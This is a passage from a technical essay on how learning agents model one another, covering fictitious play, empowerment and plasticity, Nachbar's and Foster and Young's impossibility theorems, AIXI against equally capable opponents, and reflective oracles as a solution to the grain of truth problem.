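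The agent in the middle column keeps a tally of the opponent's actions and plays the most frequent one, or heads on a tie. This is a form of fictitious play, in which a player responds optimally to the other's past frequencies. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes fictitious play as natural if the partner can be assumed to choose a fixed strategy, which here would mean playing heads with the same probability in every round. The counting opponent, however, has switched to heads by round 4. The agent's tally still shows three tails at that point, and the agent loses three rounds before the tally is level. It wins four rounds, no more than it could expect from tossing a fair coin.

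The agent wrongly assumes that the opponent is stationary. Assuming only that the opponent follows a fixed law would have done no harm, as the Bayesian agent shows. The Bayesian agent has two hypotheses about the opponent and in each round plays the side it expects the opponent to play. It starts with a weight of 0.9 on the hypothesis that the opponent plays tails 90% of the time regardless of past rounds, and 0.1 on the counting rule.

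Both hypotheses favour tails in round 1, and the agent wins. In round 2 the counting rule predicts heads, but the agent still gives tails a probability of 0.80, so it plays tails and loses. Heads had probability 1 under the counting rule and 0.1 under the alternative, so the loss raises the weight on the counting rule from 0.11 to 0.55, just enough for the agent to expect heads in round 3, with probability 0.60. The agent does not lose again. It learns how its opponent learns by changing only the weights on two fixed laws, and the weight on the counting rule rises to about 0.93 after round 3 and 0.99 after round 4.

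The counting opponent is also a fictitious player, because it plays the opposite of the agent's most frequent choice, which is its best response to the agent's past frequencies. In the middle column, both players therefore learn from each other. Each still faces an environment with a fixed law, so mutual adaptation does not by itself rule out such a law.

### Swapping the agent and the environment

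If an environment can contain a learner, does the formalism need to distinguish agents from environments? Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that the two have the same form, since each turns histories into probabilities for the next signal. Swapping the set of possible actions with the set of possible observations turns every agent into an environment, and vice versa.

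Abel and colleagues use this symmetry to relate two measures. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions influence what it observes, and plasticity is how much its observations influence what it does. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In a game between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's plasticity is how much Bob's moves influence hers. They illustrate this with poker, where a player with more chips can place more kinds of bets, which increases both that player's potential influence and the other player's potential to respond.

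#### Directed information

The measures build on information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which side influenced the other. The information theorist James Massey introduced a directed version in 1990, which adds up the influence round by round. If the agent moves first in each round, the two directions are

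I(A → O) = Σ I(a₁…aᵢ ; oᵢ | o₁…oᵢ₋₁)

I(O → A) = Σ I(o₁…oᵢ₋₁ ; aᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the upper sum measures how much the agent's actions so far help predict the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already reveal. Each term in the lower sum measures how much the observations so far help predict the next action, beyond what earlier actions reveal. For a given agent and environment, the upper sum is the agent's empowerment and the lower sum is its plasticity. To measure what an agent could do or undergo, rather than what happens in one pairing, Abel and colleagues take the largest value over a set of possible agents (for empowerment) or environments (for plasticity).

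Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin in each of n rounds to choose between two actions, and the environment echoes each action back as the observation. Each observation has one bit of uncertainty, which knowing the action removes, so I(A → O) is n bits. The echoes do not help to predict the next toss, so I(O → A) is zero. The agent's empowerment and the environment's plasticity are therefore both n bits, and the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment are both zero.

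The two directions always add up to the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

Abel and colleagues call this a conservation law. They extend it from whole histories to any two stretches of time, so a researcher can measure, for example, how the observations in one stretch affect the actions in the next.

The law also implies a trade-off between empowerment and plasticity. The mutual information between two sequences cannot exceed the information in either one, and n binary symbols carry at most n bits. Over n rounds with two possible actions and two possible observations, empowerment and plasticity therefore add up to at most n bits. In the echo example, the agent has n bits of empowerment and no plasticity. If the environment instead moved first and tossed the coin, and the agent copied it, the agent would have n bits of plasticity and no empowerment.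 Abel and colleagues prove that such extremes exist in general and call the result a tension between the two quantities. The tension applies when both are measured over the same period, so an agent can alternate between periods of influencing and periods of being influenced.

Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever's control over the light increases gradually from room to room until it is complete at the other end. As the mouse moves toward that end, it gains control over the light but has fewer opportunities to get new information from it.

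#### Is plasticity the same as learning?

The measures can reverse the picture in which the agent changes and the environment does not. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin in every round against the counting opponent, and take the opponent's coin as the observation. The opponent always starts with tails, so its first coin adds 0 bits. Its second coin depends entirely on the agent's first toss, which adds 1 bit. If the second coin is tails, the third is also tails, but if the second is heads, the third is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the third coin adds 0.5 bits on average. After three rounds, the environment has 1.5 bits of plasticity and the agent has none.

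But an agent can learn while having zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues point out that every deterministic environment gives the agent zero plasticity, because the agent's own actions determine everything it observes. The counting opponent is deterministic, so the Bayesian agent in the table has zero plasticity against it, even though the agent changed its beliefs after losing round 2. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version of plasticity based on the agent's beliefs or memory, rather than its actions, would avoid this result. They also speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By that test the counting opponent is never an agent, because a deterministic environment has no empowerment over any agent.

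The reverse can also happen, where an agent has high plasticity but little to learn. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) derives a method for finding policies with high plasticity in Markov decision processes. One test has two rooms. In the first, every action moves the agent to a random place in the room, and in the second, the agent moves exactly as it chooses. The resulting policy goes to the first room, because random events give the agent the most to react to. In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

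The swap shows that the asymmetry does not come from the basic definitions of agent and environment. *Universal Intelligence* says the framework "only describes their roles". The symmetry holds because Abel and colleagues leave out the rewards, priors and computability limits that distinguish the agent from the environment in AIXI.

### Other agents in "Reward is enough"

David Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment in "Reward is enough" (2021). They hypothesize that the abilities associated with intelligence, including social intelligence, can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*). On their view, an agent observes and affects other agents in the same way as the rest of its environment, and it will learn to anticipate, cooperate with or compete with them if this earns it more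 reward.

On this view, one agent's model can treat the other agents as part of its environment, and maximising reward in that environment is enough to produce social intelligence. The construction of subjective environments shows that the first claim, about description, is correct whenever the other agents follow strategies that respond to histories. The second claim, about learning, does not follow from the construction.

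In matching pennies, all three agents received the same reward for the same result, but they won eight, four and seven rounds. They differed in what they knew about the opponent or could consider. The tallying agent could not represent an opponent that responds to its actions, and a larger reward for winning would not have changed that. Silver and colleagues could reply that their hypothesis is about powerful and general learners, which would not be limited to such a simple model. That seems fair, but it makes the range of opponents a learner can represent as important as the reward. The textbook chapter covers only single-agent learning and leaves multi-agent learning to another chapter.

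### Which agents remain outside the models?

AIXI's class of environments includes those created by other agents, provided that the agents are computable and respond only to what they have done and observed. Such agents can learn, pursue hidden goals and adapt to their partner. Universal intelligence also counts these environments if their total reward is at most 1, although it gives complicated opponents very little weight. Weinbaum and Veitas concluded that the definition excludes environments populated by other intelligent agents, which is wrong for agents of this kind.

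A fixed probability law can describe some agents whose goals form only during the interaction. For example, an opponent could choose heads or tails at random for eleven rounds, then aim for whichever result, match or mismatch, had come up more often. It would have no goal at the start, and its eventual goal would depend partly on the agent's play. Its program would still determine the probabilities of its next choice after every history.

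But the example cannot refute Weinbaum and Veitas's stronger claim, that no distribution of responses exists before the interaction, because it starts with a program that already fixes the distribution. It shows only that learning and the absence of an initial goal are not enough to support their claim. They would need a reason to think that no such distribution exists for real agents, not just that nobody knows it.

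Including other agents in the environment also hides some facts about them. To construct player 1's environment, the modeller sums over everything player 2 perceives, including player 2's rewards. The resulting law is the same whether the counting opponent is trying to win or is a machine without goals that follows the same rule. It does not show whether player 2 is doing well, or even that player 2 exists. This part of the asymmetry remains because the other learner is only implicit in the law.

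Two kinds of opponent are still excluded. The first responds to the agent's program as well as its actions, so the agent's strategy no longer cancels out of the law. The second is as powerful as AIXI, and its incomputable strategy puts the environment outside AIXI's class.

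## What goes wrong when the other agent is as capable as the first?

An agent in matching pennies can beat the counting opponent because it can represent everything that opponent might do. A problem arises when the opponent can represent the agent equally well, because each then chooses its action based on what it expects the other to do. If one correctly predicts the other's action, the other can have a reason to act differently.

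### A predictor and its opposite

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its forecasts end up correct on every pattern that a program can generate. No computable predictor achieves this, as Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves in a few lines. Take any program p that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. Then build a sequence by running p and writing down the other bit each time:

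x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs the predictor and, at each step, outputs something other than what it predicts. The sequence this program produces is computable, yet the predictor is wrong at every step. Logicians call this kind of construction a diagonal argument.

Suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more frequent so far, or 0 on a tie. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The counts are now tied, and the cycle repeats. The result is the simple pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and p guesses every bit of it wrong. The agent that knew the counting opponent's law won every round of matching pennies in the same way, by alternating while the opponent in effect forecast the agent's more frequent coin.

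The sequence that defeats a predictor p has a Kolmogorov complexity at most a constant c greater than that of p, because its program consists of p and a few lines that flip the output. So no computable predictor can learn every sequence about as complex as itself, and one that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n − c. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a long random string is followed by endless zeros, a program that always guesses 0 will make no mistakes once the random part ends.

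Randomizing its guesses does not help the predictor much. Legg points out that the program generating the sequence can estimate the probability of each guess and output the less likely bit, so the predictor does little better than a coin toss.

More computing power does not remove the problem either. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers any forecasting rule, computable or not, and an opponent with two actions, Left and Right. The opponent can play Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of at most 1/2, and Right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round.

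Solomonoff's predictor also has an opposite of this kind, but it must be incomputable because the predictor converges on every computable sequence. The predictor succeeds on computable sequences only because no computable process can calculate its forecasts.

### Two programs that simulate each other

Players of matching pennies have an ordinary reason to behave like an opponent that contradicts every forecast. Wyeth and colleagues consider players who know each other's programs. Each wants to run the other's program to see which coin the other will play, then respond. This works if only one of them tries it. If both do, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on without end. They could not both finish, because player 1's coin would have to both match player 2's and differ from it. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to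 guess which cup Westley has poisoned by reasoning about what Westley would expect him to think.

A time limit ends the regress but makes the players unequal. If player 1 gives up after a million steps and plays heads, a player 2 with a billion steps can run player 1's whole program, including the abandoned simulation, and play tails.

Bayesian learners have this problem even if they don't read each other's programs. To forecast with a mixture, a learner has to work out what each candidate opponent would do next. If one candidate is a learner with the same hypotheses, predicting its next action requires working out its forecast of the first learner.

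### A second AIXI

AIXI avoids the endless simulation because it is a mathematical function that nobody has to run. But AIXI is incomputable, so a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments that the first one learns about.

Hutter analysed an easier case, in which AIXI plays a two-player game against a perfect minimax player. Such a player chooses the move whose worst possible outcome is best. In a finite game this opponent is computable, so AIXI can learn about it.

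When the environment contains a second AIXI, it still has a fixed law that does not depend on the first AIXI's policy. Given its prior and a rule for breaking ties, the second AIXI assigns one action to every history, whatever program the first AIXI runs. But this environment is outside the class the first AIXI considers, so it has no prior weight, and the convergence theorem does not apply to the first AIXI's forecasts.

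That does not prove the forecasts go wrong. If the second AIXI settled into playing heads forever, the first would learn to predict it, because some computable environment in its class does the same. But in matching pennies, a player that becomes predictable starts to lose, so neither AIXI has a reason to settle into such a pattern.

Hutter suspected that the difficulty was general. For any class of environments, one can define the agent that acts optimally in the mixture over that class, but for most classes, and perhaps all, an environment containing that agent seems to lie outside the class. He asked whether any interesting class contains its own optimal agent, whether two AIXIs would converge to minimax play, and whether AIXIs do well in larger groups. He ranked this as the most important problem on his 2009 list and thought a satisfactory solution would deserve a Nobel prize or a Turing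 award.

### When players learn to predict each other

Game theorists had reached the same problem from another direction. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether players who start with different beliefs about each other end up in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

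- The players repeat the same game forever and see each other's actions after every round.
- Each player knows its own payoffs, discounts future ones, and has independent beliefs about the strategy of each other player.
- Each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, which means that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use.

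The players' forecasts of future play then become accurate with probability 1. For any ε above zero, play eventually stays within ε of what an ε-Nash equilibrium would produce, where an ε-Nash equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

The accurate forecasts come from Bayesian updating, much as in the convergence theorem for a single agent. The equilibrium follows because each player responds optimally to forecasts that are nearly right, and so responds almost optimally to what the others really do. The players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. Their play comes to resemble an equilibrium even though they may stay wrong about what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

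The last assumption is much harder to satisfy than it looks, because each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs. Player 1's beliefs therefore determine which strategies player 2 has to consider possible, and vice versa. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that class.

A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium has the required property, but its players have nothing to learn. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response, but like the class of all probability laws, it is too big for a prior to give every member positive weight.

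### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer had a small example that works, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Let each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 1 in every round forever is worth 10, and receiving 3 is worth 30.

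The class contains the strategies g₁, g₂, g₃, … and g∞. The strategy gₜ cooperates until round t and defects from then on, while g∞ never defects first. All of them also defect forever once the other player has defected.

Every best response is also in this class, whatever weights the player gives to its members. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect in every later round whatever the player does, so the player's best reply is to defect too. Until then, both have cooperated in every round, so the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Each possible choice is one of the strategies in the class.

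The right answer depends on the player's beliefs. Suppose the other player will defect from now on with probability q, and otherwise never defects first. The totals from this round onward are:

| Action now | If the other defects from now on | If the other never defects first |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 30 |
| Defect | 10 | 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 |

Cooperating is better when 9q + 30(1 − q) is greater than 10q + 14(1 − q), where q is the probability that the other player defects. This holds when q is below 16/17, or about 0.94. A player who cooperates loses 1 if the other defects and gains 16 if it does not, so it should take the risk even when defection is very likely. If the possible defection is one round away, the threshold drops to about 0.85, because the player can then defect first.

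Suppose two players with such beliefs meet, and each starts with a weight of 1/2 on g∞, 1/4 on g₁, 1/8 on g₂, and so on. The best response for both is g∞, so they cooperate. Each round of cooperation rules out another strategy, and the weight on g∞ rises to 0.67 after one round, 0.80 after two and 0.97 after five. If both instead start with a weight above 16/17 on g₁, both defect at once, and each sees the other do what it expected. The players learn to predict each other in both cases, and both outcomes are equilibria, but cooperation is worth 30 to each player and defection only 10.

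Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding a single familiar strategy destroys this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Unlike the rest of the class, it goes back to cooperating if the other player does. To see what this changes, take a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use g₁ or tit-for-tat:

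| Plan | Against g₁ | Against tit-for-tat | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate unless the other defects, then defect forever | 9 | 30 | 19.5 |
| Defect forever | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Defect once, then cooperate forever if the other cooperated in round 1, and otherwise defect forever | 10 | 29.3 | 19.65 |

The last plan is the best response. Defecting in round 1 protects the player against g₁ and shows which opponent it faces. If the opponent uses tit-for-tat, the player accepts one round of punishment and cooperates from then on, which is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. Giving the other strategies small enough weights would not change this choice.

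But no strategy in the enlarged class defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. An opponent whose beliefs cover only this class would have given that sequence of moves probability zero, so it could not use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after seeing it. A modeller could add the new strategy to the class, but players would then have to allow for it in their beliefs, and their best responses could change again. Leike and colleagues call this outcome typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

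### Nachbar's evil twins

Nachbar turned this pattern into a theorem. The 1997 paper covered players who optimise exactly, and Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to players who settle for a nearly optimal strategy and may randomise. For a large family of repeated games, no beliefs about a class of strategies can satisfy three conditions together:

- Learnability: if the players use any strategies from the class, their forecasts of each other's next action become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
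- Consistency: for each player, the class contains a best response to that player's beliefs.
- Diversity: the class is not tailored to one equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues' diversity condition has two parts. The class has to contain simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed. For every randomising strategy, it also has to contain a deterministic one that only picks actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.

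The theorem applies to games such as matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a predictable player does badly. With a stake of 1, a player who commits to heads or tails can guarantee a payoff of only −1, while a player who tosses a fair coin has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does.

Matching pennies also shows how the proof works. Suppose the class contains a deterministic strategy s for player 1, who wins when the coins match. Diversity means the class also contains a strategy s′ for player 2 that plays the opposite of s after every history, which takes only one more line of code. If player 1 uses s against s′, it loses every round. By learnability, player 1 would come to forecast s′ correctly and would then see that it could win by switching coins, so s cannot have been a best response to player 1's beliefs.

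Nachbar calls s′ the "evil twin" of s. The same reasoning rules out every other deterministic strategy in the class. It also rules out the randomising strategies, because one of these is optimal only if every deterministic strategy it might produce is optimal, and diversity guarantees that the class contains at least one of those deterministic strategies, which has already been ruled out. No best response is left in the class, so consistency fails.

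Suppose two players are each certain that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias, and each starts out thinking every bias equally likely. Their beliefs are learnable, because each would learn the bias if the other really did toss such a coin, and diverse, because they exclude no bias. But a player with these beliefs almost always thinks one side of the coin more likely to come up than the other, and so makes a definite choice instead of tossing a coin. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each player were sure of being "more sophisticated than his opponent".

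The tallying agent and the counting opponent it played both fit this description. After four rounds, the agent had seen three tails and one head, so it gave tails a probability of 4/6, or about 0.67, in round 5, even though the opponent was certain to play heads.

Nachbar obtains the same result for any standard limit on complexity, such as allowing only strategies that look back a fixed number of rounds, or only those that a computer program can carry out. Each limit leaves a countable class of strategies, so a prior can give every member positive weight and make the class learnable. But to exploit what it learns, a player needs a strategy more complex than the limit allows. AIXI is in this situation when the class is all programs. In the words of the published abstract, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent "was certain would not be played".

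Nachbar claims only that caution and optimal play do not guarantee that players will learn to predict each other, and does not claim that failure is likely. Players in a Nash equilibrium do predict each other while responding optimally, but a modeller who assumes equilibrium beliefs has assumed part of what learning was supposed to explain.

Another option is to give up one of the conditions. The prisoner's dilemma class does not meet the diversity condition, because it has no strategy that defects at first and cooperates later. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens learnability instead. For play to converge to equilibrium, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination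 games, where players gain by being predictable. Wyeth and colleagues use a device called a reflective oracle to drop the requirement that strategies be deterministic.

### Foster and Young's exact indifference

Nachbar's theorem depends on what the players believe. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proves a result that holds for all beliefs and all ways of learning from past actions, as long as the players do not know each other's payoffs exactly.

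A version of matching pennies played for snacks illustrates the problem. If players A and B both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B either a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Each player knows how much it likes each outcome but not how much the other does.

Neither player can safely commit to one coin. If A is sure to play heads and B predicts this, B plays tails for certain. A can't also have predicted B correctly, since A would then have played tails. For both to predict well, at least one has to randomise, and a rational player randomises only when both coins have exactly the same expected value. Foster and Young suppose that B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B would then have to value the four outcomes so that

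0.127 × u(buy a cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink a coke) + 0.873 × u(buy a shake)

where u is B's utility for each outcome. If B's utilities are random draws from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. The forecast cannot adjust itself to make the equation true either. B's tastes carry no information about what A will do, because A does not know them, so a sensible forecast depends only on the past actions that both players have seen. For each length of history, there are only finitely many such forecasts.

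A very small difference in payoffs can cause a large error. Suppose A wins 1.02 when both coins show heads, and every other win or loss is 1. A is indifferent between heads and tails only if it forecasts that B will play heads with probability exactly 100/201, or about 0.4975. If A's forecast is 0.5, the expected payoff from heads is higher by 0.01, so A plays heads for certain. If B predicts this and plays tails for certain, A's forecast is wrong by 0.5.

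The full theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses every action with positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution is added to each payoff, and only the player who receives that payoff learns the amount. The players may be patient or impatient, and they respond to their forecasts with perfect rationality. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to equilibrium. The standard for prediction is lenient, since it allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

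Patient players make the proof harder, because they compare whole plans rather than single rounds. Foster and Young first show that if both players predicted well over a long enough stretch, neither could expect to win much. The other would have to expect a matching loss, which it could avoid by tossing a fair coin. Both players therefore have to randomise throughout the stretch, because if one made a nearly certain choice, the other could predict it and win easily. To randomise, a player has to be indifferent between playing one action throughout the stretch and playing the other throughout. That condition is again an equation in the player's own payoffs, and random payoffs satisfy it with probability zero.

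The theorem does not rule out several kinds of success. In matching pennies with known stakes of a dollar, both players can toss fair coins and forecast 1/2, which makes them both rational and correct. Even when the players mispredict each other, an observer may see a regular pattern. In games like matching pennies, the choices of two players using fictitious play approach equal shares of heads and tails over time, although neither player learns to predict the next coin. Foster and Young also assume exact optimisation, so their proof does not apply to players who randomise when two actions are only nearly equal in value. For other finite games with normally distributed random amounts, they prove only that failure has a positive probability.

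### Which pairs of agents can learn about each other?

These results still allow an agent to learn about a weaker one, as AIXI can about computable opponents. A stronger agent could also learn to predict AIXI. Hutter notes that with a finite lifetime, AIXI's actions are limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right action, though nobody can tell when they have settled. A device that could determine whether any given program ever stops would be enough to compute the final guess. An agent whose hypotheses included everything computable with such a device could therefore include AIXI among its possible opponents. But AIXI could not include that agent among its own, and two of these stronger agents would have the same problem with each other as two AIXIs.

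Weinbaum and Veitas's objection is therefore correct in a narrower form. AIXI's class of environments excludes opponents that can learn about AIXI as well as AIXI learns about them. Even when players are equally capable, the impossibility theorems rule out only a general guarantee that players with broad beliefs will both respond optimally and learn to predict each other. Two such players can still do both in the prisoner's dilemma class, or when they start in equilibrium.

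## Can a class of strategies contain its own best learners?

A class can contain the best responses of players who learn over it if its strategies have access to a common source of answers about one another. Leike and colleagues built such a class in 2016 by giving every program access to a reflective oracle, rather than adding the missing strategies one at a time. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. According to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed it from Paul Christiano's ideas.

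### What a reflective oracle answers

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult in the middle of a calculation and that returns an answer in one step. A query to a reflective oracle has three parts: a program T, an input x and a probability p. T outputs 0 or 1, may toss coins, and may itself consult the oracle. The question is whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The answer has to meet two conditions:

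- If T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If T outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle returns 0.

The conditions don't determine the oracle's answer to every query. If T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may return either answer or choose between them at random. The same can hold for a range of p when T may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never finishes with probability 0.2. The oracle must then return 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5, but it may return either answer for p from 0.3 to 0.5.

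Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter rule. The oracle must have a single cut-off q, here somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. It returns 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and may randomise only when p equals q. In effect, the oracle treats T as a program that always finishes and outputs 1 with probability q. Another program can find q to any precision by querying the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it can never confirm that q is exactly 1/2, because the answers at that point may be random.

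That gap in what programs can find out is what saves the oracle from contradiction. Let T be a program that queries whether T itself outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. (A standard construction lets a program contain its own description.) If the oracle returns 1 with probability a, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. There are three possibilities:

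- If a is less than 1/2, T outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always return 1. But then a is 1, a contradiction.
- If a is greater than 1/2, T outputs 0 more than half the time, so the oracle must always return 0. But then a is 0, again a contradiction.
- If a is exactly 1/2, T outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may return anything, including a random answer.

Every reflective oracle therefore has to answer this query with a fair coin toss. If T used 0.7 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.3, and T would output 1 with probability 0.7. A program can defeat a computable predictor by calculating its forecast and doing the opposite, but this doesn't work against a reflective oracle, because reversing a fair coin toss produces another fair coin toss.

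### Why such an oracle exists

A little algebra gives the answer for a single contrary program. But a reflective oracle has to answer every query consistently at once, and each answer can change what many other programs do. The proof that such an oracle exists uses an infinite-dimensional version of the fixed-point theorem that game theorists use to prove that games have Nash equilibria.

Wyeth and colleagues start from an arbitrary table that lists how likely the oracle is to return 1 to each query and how likely each program is to give each output. They then define which tables are acceptable responses to it. The new entry for a query must be 1 if the program's output probability in the old table is above the query's threshold p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new entry for a program must be the average of the old entries for the states it could be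 in one step later. By the theorem, some table is an acceptable response to itself, and that table describes a reflective oracle.

The theorem applies only if the average of any two acceptable tables is also acceptable. An oracle restricted to answering 0 or 1 would not meet this requirement, because the average of 0 and 1 is neither. The contrary program shows that such an oracle cannot exist.

This proof does not say how to find the table. Leike and colleagues describe a search that does so in the limit:

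1. Put all possible queries in a numbered list. At level k, consider only the first k queries, and round the answer probabilities to multiples of 2^(−k).
2. Test a partial table by running the programs in those queries for k steps and checking that no answer violates the conditions. Outputs that have not appeared by then do not count.
3. If the table passes, extend it to level k + 1, changing the old entries by at most 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

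The search never runs out of tables, because rounding a true reflective oracle gives a passing table at every level. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the search returns to it only finitely often and each entry eventually settles. At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable. But nobody can tell when an entry has settled, because a table that has passed a thousand levels may still have no extension that passes at some later level.

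Such an oracle cannot decide in general whether a program ever stops. A program T could run another program and output 1 if that program stops. If the other program runs forever, so does T, and the oracle can still return 1.

Leike and colleagues prove that no cleverer method works with every reflective oracle. If one did, it would work with the limit-computable oracle, and a program could use it to calculate that oracle's answers to any precision. The program could then calculate the oracle's answer about the program's own output, without querying the oracle, and output the opposite of that answer. Since the program's output would be certain, the oracle would have to give a definite and correct answer about it, but the program's output would make that answer wrong.

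### Learning and responding inside the class

A strategy belongs to the new class if a program with access to the oracle can carry it out. The class includes every computable strategy and some that are not computable. These programs can be put in a numbered list, so a prior can give each of them positive weight. The list can include programs that might run forever, because the oracle's cut-offs turn them into complete strategies.

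To solve the grain of truth problem, the class must also contain the best responses of players whose beliefs range over it. Such a player first forecasts with a mixture of all the strategies in the class, then responds to the forecast.

Forecasting is straightforward if the prior weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision, because a program with the oracle can then calculate the mixture too. Simplicity weights like AIXI's are harder, because they add up to less than 1 and programs can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle them with a program that consults the oracle about itself. The resulting mixture gives every history at least w times the probability that a strategy of weight w gives it, though it is not exactly the weighted average. The convergence theorem for a single agent depends on the same inequality.

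Given a forecast, a player could calculate the value of each action and pick the higher one. But if two actions are equally good, no amount of calculation will prove that they are, and the program may never finish. The oracle gets around this. For actions A and B with values between 0 and 1, the player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + V(A) − V(B)) / 2

and queries whether this is greater than 1/2. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle returns 1 and the player takes A. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may return anything, but then either action is a best response.

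The best response is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class, and every other player already gives it positive weight. AIXI, by contrast, is outside the class it learns over.

Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply to the class because the class lacks some deterministic strategies that the theorem requires. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, queries what the t-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. This strategy differs from each deterministic program in at least one round, so the class lacks a deterministic strategy that can replace it in every round, which Nachbar's proof needs.

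Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then "immediately implies" that Bayesian players converge to equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later judged that the 2016 paper's solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem was not fully correct in its formulation or proof. The paper defined a class of environments but not the class of strategies that the theorem needs, and it wrongly said that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper supplies the missing class and proof. It also extends the oracle from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number, which requires the stricter cut-off rule.

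### Bayesian players in a known game

The first convergence result covers the known repeated games of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, provided the payoffs are computable. Each player uses the mixture as its belief about every other player and responds optimally. These beliefs contain a grain of truth, so the theorem applies, and play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The players do not aim for an equilibrium, and they reach one only once they have learned to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues point out that in rock, paper, scissors, a Bayesian who has seen an opponent mostly choose rock might well choose paper instead of randomising as classical game theory prescribes.

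This result is surprising in a game like matching pennies. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins, but a Bayesian player never needs to choose at random, because some definite choice is always at least as good. The randomness that the equilibrium requires comes from the oracle.

This is easiest to see with two players who know each other's programs and care only about the current round. Player 1, who wants the coins to match, asks the oracle whether player 2 will play heads with probability greater than 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Player 2 asks the same about player 1 and plays the opposite. If player 1 were more likely to play heads, player 2 would certainly play tails, and so would player 1, which is a contradiction. If player 1 were more likely to play tails, player 2 would play heads, and so would player 1, which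 is again a contradiction. Both players must therefore play heads with probability 1/2. Without an oracle, the two programs would simulate each other forever.

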